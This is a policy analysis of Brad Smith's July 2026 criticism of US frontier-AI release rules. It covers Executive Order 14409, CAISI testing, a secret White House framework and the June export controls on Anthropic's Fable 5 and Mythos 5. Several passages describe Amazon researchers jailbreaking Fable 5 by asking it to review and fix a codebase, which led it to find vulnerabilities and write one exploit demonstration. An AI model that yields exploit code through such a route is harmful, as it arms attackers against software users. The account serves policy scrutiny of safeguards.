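# Brad Smith's July 2026 criticism of US AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules"

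## What Brad Smith said and what he was responding to

In June 2026 the US government twice moved to restrict access to new AI models. The Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 family. Congress had passed no law on when an AI model may go on sale. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, criticised this approach in an interview published in *Fortune* on 9 July.

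Smith is a lawyer and has long been Microsoft's chief voice on law and public policy. Nolan (2026) interviewed him for *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* on the sidelines of the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference. The summit was in Geneva, according to *The problem with U.S. AI policy* (Nusca, 2026). Smith told Nolan that everyone is reluctant to call for regulation, yet the United States already has "regulation without transparent or complete rules." He added that "without rules, businesses can't plan."

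President Donald Trump's executive order on AI security, signed on 2 June, shows this reluctance. In the opening paragraph of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Trump had called off an earlier signing event in May because he disliked the draft, according to the public broadcaster PBS. Smith argued that a government is regulating if it decides when a model may go on sale, even if it doesn't call this regulation.

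Smith's criticism was closer to a call for better government oversight than a complaint about too much of it. He thought Washington was right to step in over Fable 5 and that the most advanced models need assessment before release. He wanted the government to have better tools and "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done."

Both affected companies had already made similar points. On the evening of the Commerce order, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government control over early access should not become the long-term default. Unlike Smith, who defended the decision to act, Anthropic thought the evidence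 against Fable 5 was far too thin to justify a recall.

The interview is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted to say publicly that week, but much weaker evidence that Smith's claims are true. Microsoft had a commercial interest because it offers Anthropic's models to customers through its cloud service.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most customers use one by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers and receiving answers, which is called API (application programming interface) access. The developer keeps the model weights and doesn't give these customers a copy. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up the working model.

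Developers fit these models with safeguards against dangerous requests, and a jailbreak gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely in seriousness, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) separates narrow ones, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The Commerce order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classed this jailbreak as narrow and minor.

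Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Two features of this law matter for the Anthropic case. The legal forum Just Security explains that Commerce can privately "inform" a single company that it now needs a licence, through what lawyers call an is-informed letter. The law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An export order can therefore extend to people who never leave the country, and the Anthropic order covered the company's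 own foreign employees.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, does the technical work of testing frontier models. Its researchers examined Fable 5's safeguards in June and GPT-5.6 before its public launch. The department therefore housed both the researchers who tested the models and the officials who could block their export.

### From the executive order to the launch of GPT-5.6

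- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, goes to a small group of cybersecurity partners.
- **12 June:** Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic switches them off for everyone.
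- **25 June:** The administration has asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
- **26 June:** OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a few partners only. Commerce lets Mythos 5 return to a list of named organisations, a step covered in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **30 June:** Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models, after Anthropic agrees to conditions that the German broadcaster DW listed. Fable 5 is back the next day.
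- **7 July:** The administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, a source tells the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- **9 July:** OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. *Fortune* publishes the Smith interview the same day.

By the time the interview appeared, Fable 5 was back on sale and GPT-5.6 was hours from release. Smith was worried about the next model rather than one still blocked. The two June cases gave companies little guidance because the government had handled them differently. OpenAI called its delay voluntary, Fortune (2026) noted, whereas Anthropic disputed its order but had to comply. Axios described the government and the companies as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time."

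### Five claims

Smith's remarks come down to five claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. **Washington was right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk.** Smith's quoted words are careful. He said the government "got information that led it to conclude" that the risk was urgent, and that a government with such information is right to act. This defends a decision on the strength of what officials believed at the time, and does not vouch for the belief. Nolan's paraphrase, in which the concern was "genuine", goes a step further. Anthropic contests exactly that step: every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

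2. **The government had only one regulatory tool, export control.** Taken literally this is too strong. By Smith's own account officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and turned to export law when it refused, and with OpenAI a request was enough. The claim makes better sense if it is about compulsory tools. One might suspect that the request to OpenAI worked because the company had just watched a rival lose two products, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before then. There is also some doubt whether the government had even the one tool. The use of export law was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched rules about transfers of technology to cover the mere use of a model.

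3. **The resulting rules are neither transparent nor complete.** This is the heart of the interview. Nolan adds particulars of her own: the government had published no standard for either case, and had not disclosed which models it would vet in future or who counts as a "trusted partner", meaning an organisation that may have a frontier model before the public does.

4. **Businesses therefore cannot plan, and foreign buyers need certainty of supply.** Smith said that people abroad "will not buy what we have to sell" without confidence that the supply will continue. The "we" is worth noticing, since this is a forecast about customers from a man whose company sells to them. It also joins two problems that may have different cures. A business that builds a product on a model wants to know in advance when the government might withdraw it, and published rules would help. A foreign ministry or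 hospital fears being cut off at all. A perfectly clear rule that let Washington do so might only confirm the fear, and strengthen the case for what governments call sovereign AI, the effort to control the models and computing infrastructure their countries depend on.

5. **The order was meant to take the model away from everyone, and foreigners misread it as aimed at them.** "They asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market," Smith said, and the export order was the lever that officials pulled when the company declined. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also told an audience that Europe had misread the move. The effect was certainly universal: Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. But the order itself named foreign nationals. Lutnick's stated ground, in the letter that Reuters saw and described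 in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Smith gave no source for his account of what officials intended.

The last of these claims is awkward for the government, which Smith was partly defending. If officials also wanted Fable 5 off the American market, they used an export law to carry out a domestic recall and did not give their full reason in the letter. That might reassure customers abroad, but it would make the rules harder for everyone else to understand.

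### What "transparent" and "complete" require

Smith did not define "transparent" or "complete", but if he meant them in their ordinary senses, he was making two separate complaints. A rule is transparent if the people it affects can read it, and complete if it specifies which models it covers, what test applies, who decides and what remedy there is.

A rule can be transparent but incomplete. Executive Order 14409 is published in the Federal Register, but it leaves its key category, the "covered frontier model", to a classified benchmarking process and a decision by the director of the National Security Agency. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Congressional Research Service on the day the interview appeared, points out that the order does not define the term. Agencies had until 1 August to do so.

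The Commerce letter had the reverse pattern, at least in part. It named two models, so Anthropic knew what it covered. But the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security observed. Six days later, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress were still asking Commerce to confirm which regulation it had relied on. Even Anthropic, which had the Commerce letter, complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern.

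Some secrecy is defensible, because a published list of the exact hacking tasks that trigger government review would help attackers and any developer who wanted to stay just below the threshold. But the government could keep those tasks secret and still publish other parts of the rules, just as an examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure.

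Smith's complaint can be restated as five questions to ask about any rule on releasing frontier models. The first is about transparency, and the other four are about completeness.

- Can developers, customers and the public read the rule and find its legal basis?
- Which models does it cover, and can a developer find out before release?
- What test must a model pass, and what must an organisation show to become a trusted partner?
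- Who decides, and by when?
- What remedy is there: what may the government order, what would end a restriction, and where can a company appeal?

Smith did not answer them in the interview either. He called for more tools and a light touch, but did not name an agency, threshold or court.

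## The written federal rules on releasing frontier models

Four written instruments came closest to being federal rules on the release of frontier models in 2026. The most important is Executive Order 14409. The others are CAISI's testing agreements with the leading developers, a framework the White House completed under the order in August, and an AI safety accord that six companies signed in September. None is a statute or regulation, and on paper a company may decline to take part in any of them. They show what officials promised but not how officials used their power.

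### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order covers frontier models in less than a page of the Federal Register. It gave three departments 60 days to produce a test and a procedure: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

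Models are classed as covered frontier models based on a threshold on a classified benchmark that measures only cyber capability. The order would therefore not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

The text is unclear about who decides what. The departments are to "determine the threshold", but a later sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Read literally, the director sets the threshold. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, takes the sentence to mean that the director designates individual models. The difference is small if the benchmark gives a clear score, but otherwise someone has to judge each model, and a developer would want to know who.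 Either way, an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST, a point stressed in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray.

The procedure for developers has three steps, all voluntary:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
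3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

For the second step, the order counts 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than its release to the public. News reports usually describe this step simply as 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with those partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was at that stage for 13 days.

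The order also doesn't define a safe model or give officials any power to delay an unsafe one. That is consistent with a voluntary scheme, but it leaves developers to guess how the government would respond to a bad result.

The order gives a purpose for trusted partners' early access but doesn't set out what an organisation must show to become a partner. Early access should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 adds that agencies should help certain operators get access to covered models where appropriate, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, presents a hypothetical case in which the government secretly chooses the Republican National Committee as a partner before an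 election and turns down its Democratic counterpart. That would be hard to reconcile with the order's stated purpose, but no published rule excludes it.

The last sentence of section 3 says that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions, including the Commerce order against Anthropic, a "stark contradiction" of this sentence. They may contradict its spirit, but they don't contradict its text, which only stops officials from using section 3 as the authority for such a requirement. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had by law, so the order does not promise that the government will never block a release.

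That was a small concession. Just Security argued that the administration would have needed a statute to create a licensing scheme lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer could not use it to sue if the NSA misjudged its model or kept it for 40 days. Most executive orders contain the same sentence, so it is not a sign of bad faith, but the order offers no route of appeal.

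### The draft that Trump declined to sign

The version of the order that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump had said he was worried about the American lead over China. The two-month difference matters a good deal to companies that release several frontier models a year.

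*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the signed order with a leaked draft and finds that the shorter review is the only major difference. Its author opposes the order as groundwork for a licensing regime, and so had some reason to stress the continuity, but was also surprised by it, having expected Trump's objections to produce a much weaker order. If the comparison is right, the delay in May shortened the review but didn't make the rules any easier to read.

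### CAISI's testing agreements

The government began testing unreleased models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available for testing since 2024, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements that month, so Microsoft had a testing arrangement with CAISI two months before Smith complained about missing rules.

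CAISI looks for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and other areas of national security, a wider range than the order covers. It has not published a 
threshold for passing its tests, and its job is to test models, not to approve them. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

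The James Madison Institute thought that testing of this kind was enough. Developers could share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would give officials time to prepare without a new law. The institute thought a regulatory choke point would sooner or later become a political tool for whichever administration held it. On this view, the agreements are incomplete on purpose, because a body that can't block anything doesn't need an appeals procedure. The argument's weakness is that officials who learn something alarming from a test will still want to act on it, and if the testing agreement gives them no way to do so, they will look for a law that does.

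CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. In June the White House told it to stop, citing national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). CAISI would keep testing but share the results only with other parts of government. Catenaa, which published the article, is a minor outlet, but an Associated Press story supported its main point in November. That story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described CAISI as a tiny division that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

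NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. Outsiders can read how CAISI thinks such a test should work, but they can't read what it found when it tested Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

It has also become less clear who runs the testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISI around April, and by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed both details to the news site The Information. The Associated Press story, also carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), added that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

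### The framework due on 1 August

When Smith gave his interview in July, the framework under the order was not yet due. The government had promised that within weeks it would fill some of the gaps he complained about.

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, The Next Web reported. On 4 August officials went through the document with staff from a larger group of companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said that the White House had no plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under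 wraps* (2026).

Reports differ on whether the companies saw a final text on 4 August. Axios called the framework "recently completed". Forlini (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the companies had come to review the "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. People at the meeting had suggested another event on the proposal.

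The evidence suggests that the text was final. The White House said the work was complete, and a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) still described the framework as finalised in August. Both accounts could be true if officials had finished the document by the deadline but were still willing to amend it. No revised version is known.

Forlini also established that Microsoft was present, along with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. So less than four weeks after Smith's interview, Microsoft knew more about the rules than its customers did.

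Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. The most important leak concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would not apply to them, citing three people familiar with the policy. The order covers any model above the threshold, with no exception for open-weight models.

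A check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. The practical argument for exempting open models is that they were still less capable than the best American products, and that many come from Chinese developers who would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But the exemption is only safe while open models stay well below the threshold, and outsiders can't tell how close they are because the threshold is secret.

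Pressure to publish the framework came from senators and outside organisations. In a letter that MeriTalk quoted in August, senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, told Trump that the framework "must be public". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had joined the appeal.

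It did not work, and Democrats were still asking about the secret text in October, according to the headline of *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

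The public also can't tell whether officials have used the procedure on a particular model, because the order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model is covered. A company could complete the procedure for a model, or decline to, without its customers knowing.

### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

The White House declined to comment to Axios on the decision not to publish. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else, so the case for secrecy has to be largely inferred.

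There is a good case for keeping the benchmark and its threshold secret. Publishing them would help attackers, as well as developers who want their models to stay under the threshold. It would also spoil the test, because published tasks tend to end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers will score well without having the skill.

These reasons don't apply to the whole framework. The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. Unclassified documents can still be sensitive, but officials could have tried to classify the procedure too if they had thought it was dangerous to reveal. Chris McGuire, who works on China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

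The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, already combines secret evidence with public procedure. It keeps companies' filings confidential and relies on classified intelligence, but its regulations are public, and by law it has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had to give up a group of wind farm projects, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. A review of AI models could have similar deadlines and a right of reply while keeping its test questions secret.

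Disclosure rules for trusted partners should distinguish the list of names from the criteria for joining it. Hackers could use the list to find out which organisations hold a powerful model that the public can't get, so officials could reasonably keep it private. The criteria would reveal much less. Publishing them would help a hospital decide whether to apply and give a company that had been turned down a basis for challenging the decision.

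Even the threshold need not be wholly secret. Cooley's lawyers contrast the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Any developer can check whether its model exceeds that figure. But training compute is a crude measure and does not directly measure a model's ability to hack. A cyber benchmark should identify dangerous models more accurately, an advantage the EU gives up for clarity.

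Agencies can amend a public procedure, though doing so takes longer and they have to explain the change. Officials might object that this would make it hard to keep up with technology that changes every few months, and the order does tell them to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it. But making agencies explain their changes is a large part of the reason for having a public procedure.

Secrecy also hurts some companies more than others. The developer of a leading model can ask the government whether the model is covered and get an answer, even if it never sees the threshold. That is tolerable for a large laboratory in regular contact with Washington. A start-up outside the meetings has less information, and Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a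 libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria, who the trusted partners were or which companies had been invited. Customers are worse off still, because the order gives them nobody to ask. Smith's point that businesses can't plan therefore applies more to the firms that buy frontier models than to the few that build them.

### The September accord

The administration did publish a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump posted on his social network on 29 September. Microsoft had not signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

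The accord contained four commitments but no dates. A White House account on X published the dates in a statement on 3 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Neither the accord nor the statement sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

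External auditors could eventually provide some of the "verifiable evidence" that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for in place of trust in institutions. But these commitments cover how companies supervise themselves. They don't establish when a developer may release a model or limit what the government may do to stop it.

Judging by these four documents, Smith was right that the rules are incomplete. None of them contains a public test for release or a way to appeal. His complaint about transparency is only partly right. Anyone can read the order and the accord, but the White House withheld the framework, which was supposed to contain the working details.

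| Question | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI agreements | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it and find its legal basis? | Yes, though it cites only the president's general authority | In part: the agreements are public knowledge, but test results are not | No: only companies in the process get the details | Yes, as a set of voluntary pledges |
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified cyber threshold; a developer can ask | Those that developers make available | Reportedly the top US models, with open-weight models exempt | It applies to six companies, not to particular models |
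| What is the test, and who can be a trusted partner? | A classified cyber benchmark; no criteria for partners | Tests for cyber, biological and other security risks; no published pass mark | Undisclosed | Companies set their own minimum standards; no rule on partners |
| Who decides, and by when? | The NSA's director; no deadline for deciding | CAISI tests, and the developer decides on release | Undisclosed | The companies, with first deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
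| What can the government order, and where can a company appeal? | No new power to block a release, and no right of appeal | Nothing: testing is voluntary | Undisclosed | Nothing: the pledges are voluntary |

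## How the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Participation is voluntary under every written rule described so far. The two June cases show what officials did, and what they told the companies, when they wanted a model withdrawn or held back.

Published documents cover only part of what happened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12, 26 and 30 June, and reporters or lawyers have quoted all three letters. Anthropic and OpenAI also issued statements. The rest of the account comes from officials and people close to the companies, most of whom spoke anonymously. In Anthropic's case, the company and the government also each had a motive to blame the other.

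### Anthropic and the government before June

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms that would let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its models on government work, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). No American business had received that label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

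Anthropic and the government had a separate dispute over foreign access to Mythos. In April Anthropic gave an early version to a small group of American firms so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It later showed the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting.

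The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that firm a couple of weeks before the June order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

So officials had considered this tool and had worried about foreign users before anyone reported a jailbreak. That may help explain why the June order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, whose safeguards Amazon had tested. A simpler explanation is that the two products share one underlying model.

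### The launch and the Amazon report

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic said that in the preceding weeks the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping it try to break the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. Officials complained afterwards that the company had failed to "honor" the new executive order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) also cites sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that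 Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. But the order was a week old, its review was voluntary, and agencies had until August to design the procedure, so it's hard to say what honoring it would have involved.

Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within two days. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

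Accounts differ on how Jassy came to do this. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials scheduled for another reason, and that they referred him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked Amazon about the new model and Jassy replied on that call. Amazon will say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

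Amazon's role in triggering the order is well established, since Anthropic wrote that the order followed Amazon's report. It is much less clear whether Amazon wanted that result. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' sources. Those companies have not been publicly named, so outsiders can't judge whether they had found anything new or were repeating Amazon's finding.

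### Friday 12 June

The two sides broadly agree on the sequence of events that day. They disagree about what was said.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss the model | Unnamed officials, in Politico |
| About noon | Officials ask for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is on the phone within an hour and a quarter | A person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
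| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| Time not given | Amodei joins three calls with about half a dozen senior officials | Unnamed officials, in Politico |
| 5.21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic, in its public statement |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Reporters at Axios |

Officials told Politico that they could not reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false".

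The 90-minute deadline seems to have started with the 1 pm phone call, although some later accounts, including one by The Decoder, count it from the letter's arrival. Anthropic needed until about 10 pm to comply. If the deadline had started with the letter, the company would have missed it by about three hours and risked criminal penalties, yet the officials who criticised it that weekend did not accuse it of that. Anthropic wrote that the order itself took effect immediately. The company therefore had a little over four hours' warning that the government wanted the models down, but no notice of the legal order.

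In the letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it must apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", regardless of location. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he set out how to apply. He warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

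Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described its reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick feared foreign military intelligence would use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws on that kind of intelligence use. He probably named a type of danger without giving any facts to show that it had arisen. Officials had talked to Anthropic about a jailbreak, but the company had to infer the connection, which is that a foreign spy could use a jailbroken model.

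Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Export lawyers doubted from the start that the law covered a model that customers use over the internet.

As written, the order still allowed American citizens to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were American. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including engineers at Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

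Anthropic complied and responded publicly that evening. It apologised to customers, called the episode "a misunderstanding" and objected to the standard that the order implied. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would in effect halt every new release in the industry. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts suggested that officials did want guardrails that nobody could bypass.

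### Whether officials asked Anthropic first

Smith's claim that officials turned to export law only after Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 closely matches the government's version. David Sacks, a White House adviser and one of the few people to speak under their own names, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and used the controls only as a last resort.

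A person close to Anthropic replied that there was "never any begging" and that the company received only the 90-minute deadline, without details of the threat. Another source told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

The two versions differ in tone, but in both, officials demanded a withdrawal before they sent the letter, and Anthropic did not withdraw the models. The officials who spoke to Politico did not describe a flat refusal. They said Amodei defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to pulling the model. Several hours passed between the first call and the letter, enough time for a hard deadline to expire and a long argument to follow.

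Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, too little time to fix the flaw, which Sacks described as the alternative to withdrawing the model. Its eventual fix was newly trained software that it announced more than two weeks later. At the time, it could only withdraw the models or refuse. Smith is right that a demand came before the order, but his short account makes the exchange sound more carefully considered than it was.

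He also said that the government meant to take the model away from everyone, and that foreigners misread the order as aimed at them. The record partly supports him on Fable 5. Both sides say officials wanted the model taken down altogether and turned to a rule about foreigners only when that failed.

The claim fits Mythos 5 less well. Officials had worried for weeks about which foreign organisations could use Mythos, and when Commerce began to relax the controls, it restored access for American institutions first, so a foreign partner still waiting at the end of June had not misunderstood the controls.

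### How serious the risk was

Both sides accept that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was dangerous. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The two sides disagree about how much of that ability Amazon's technique made available despite Fable 5's safeguards.

The government's side gave few details to support its conclusions. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof". Sacks rejected the idea that the jailbreak was trivial. In describing the administration's concerns, Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak.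 Nolan noted that Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

On 12 June, Anthropic said that the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known. By the end of the month, it had repeated Amazon's exercise on other models. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one piece of attack code.

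Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system ask every day. Hers is the closest to an outside opinion, though she was not wholly neutral because Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

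Anthropic later proposed a way to settle such arguments. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others it began drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could come across it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because asking a model to check and repair code takes little skill and is an obvious thing to try. The argument on 12 June may have ended without agreement because officials were struck by how easily the researchers got past the safeguards, while Amodei was thinking about how little they gained by doing so.

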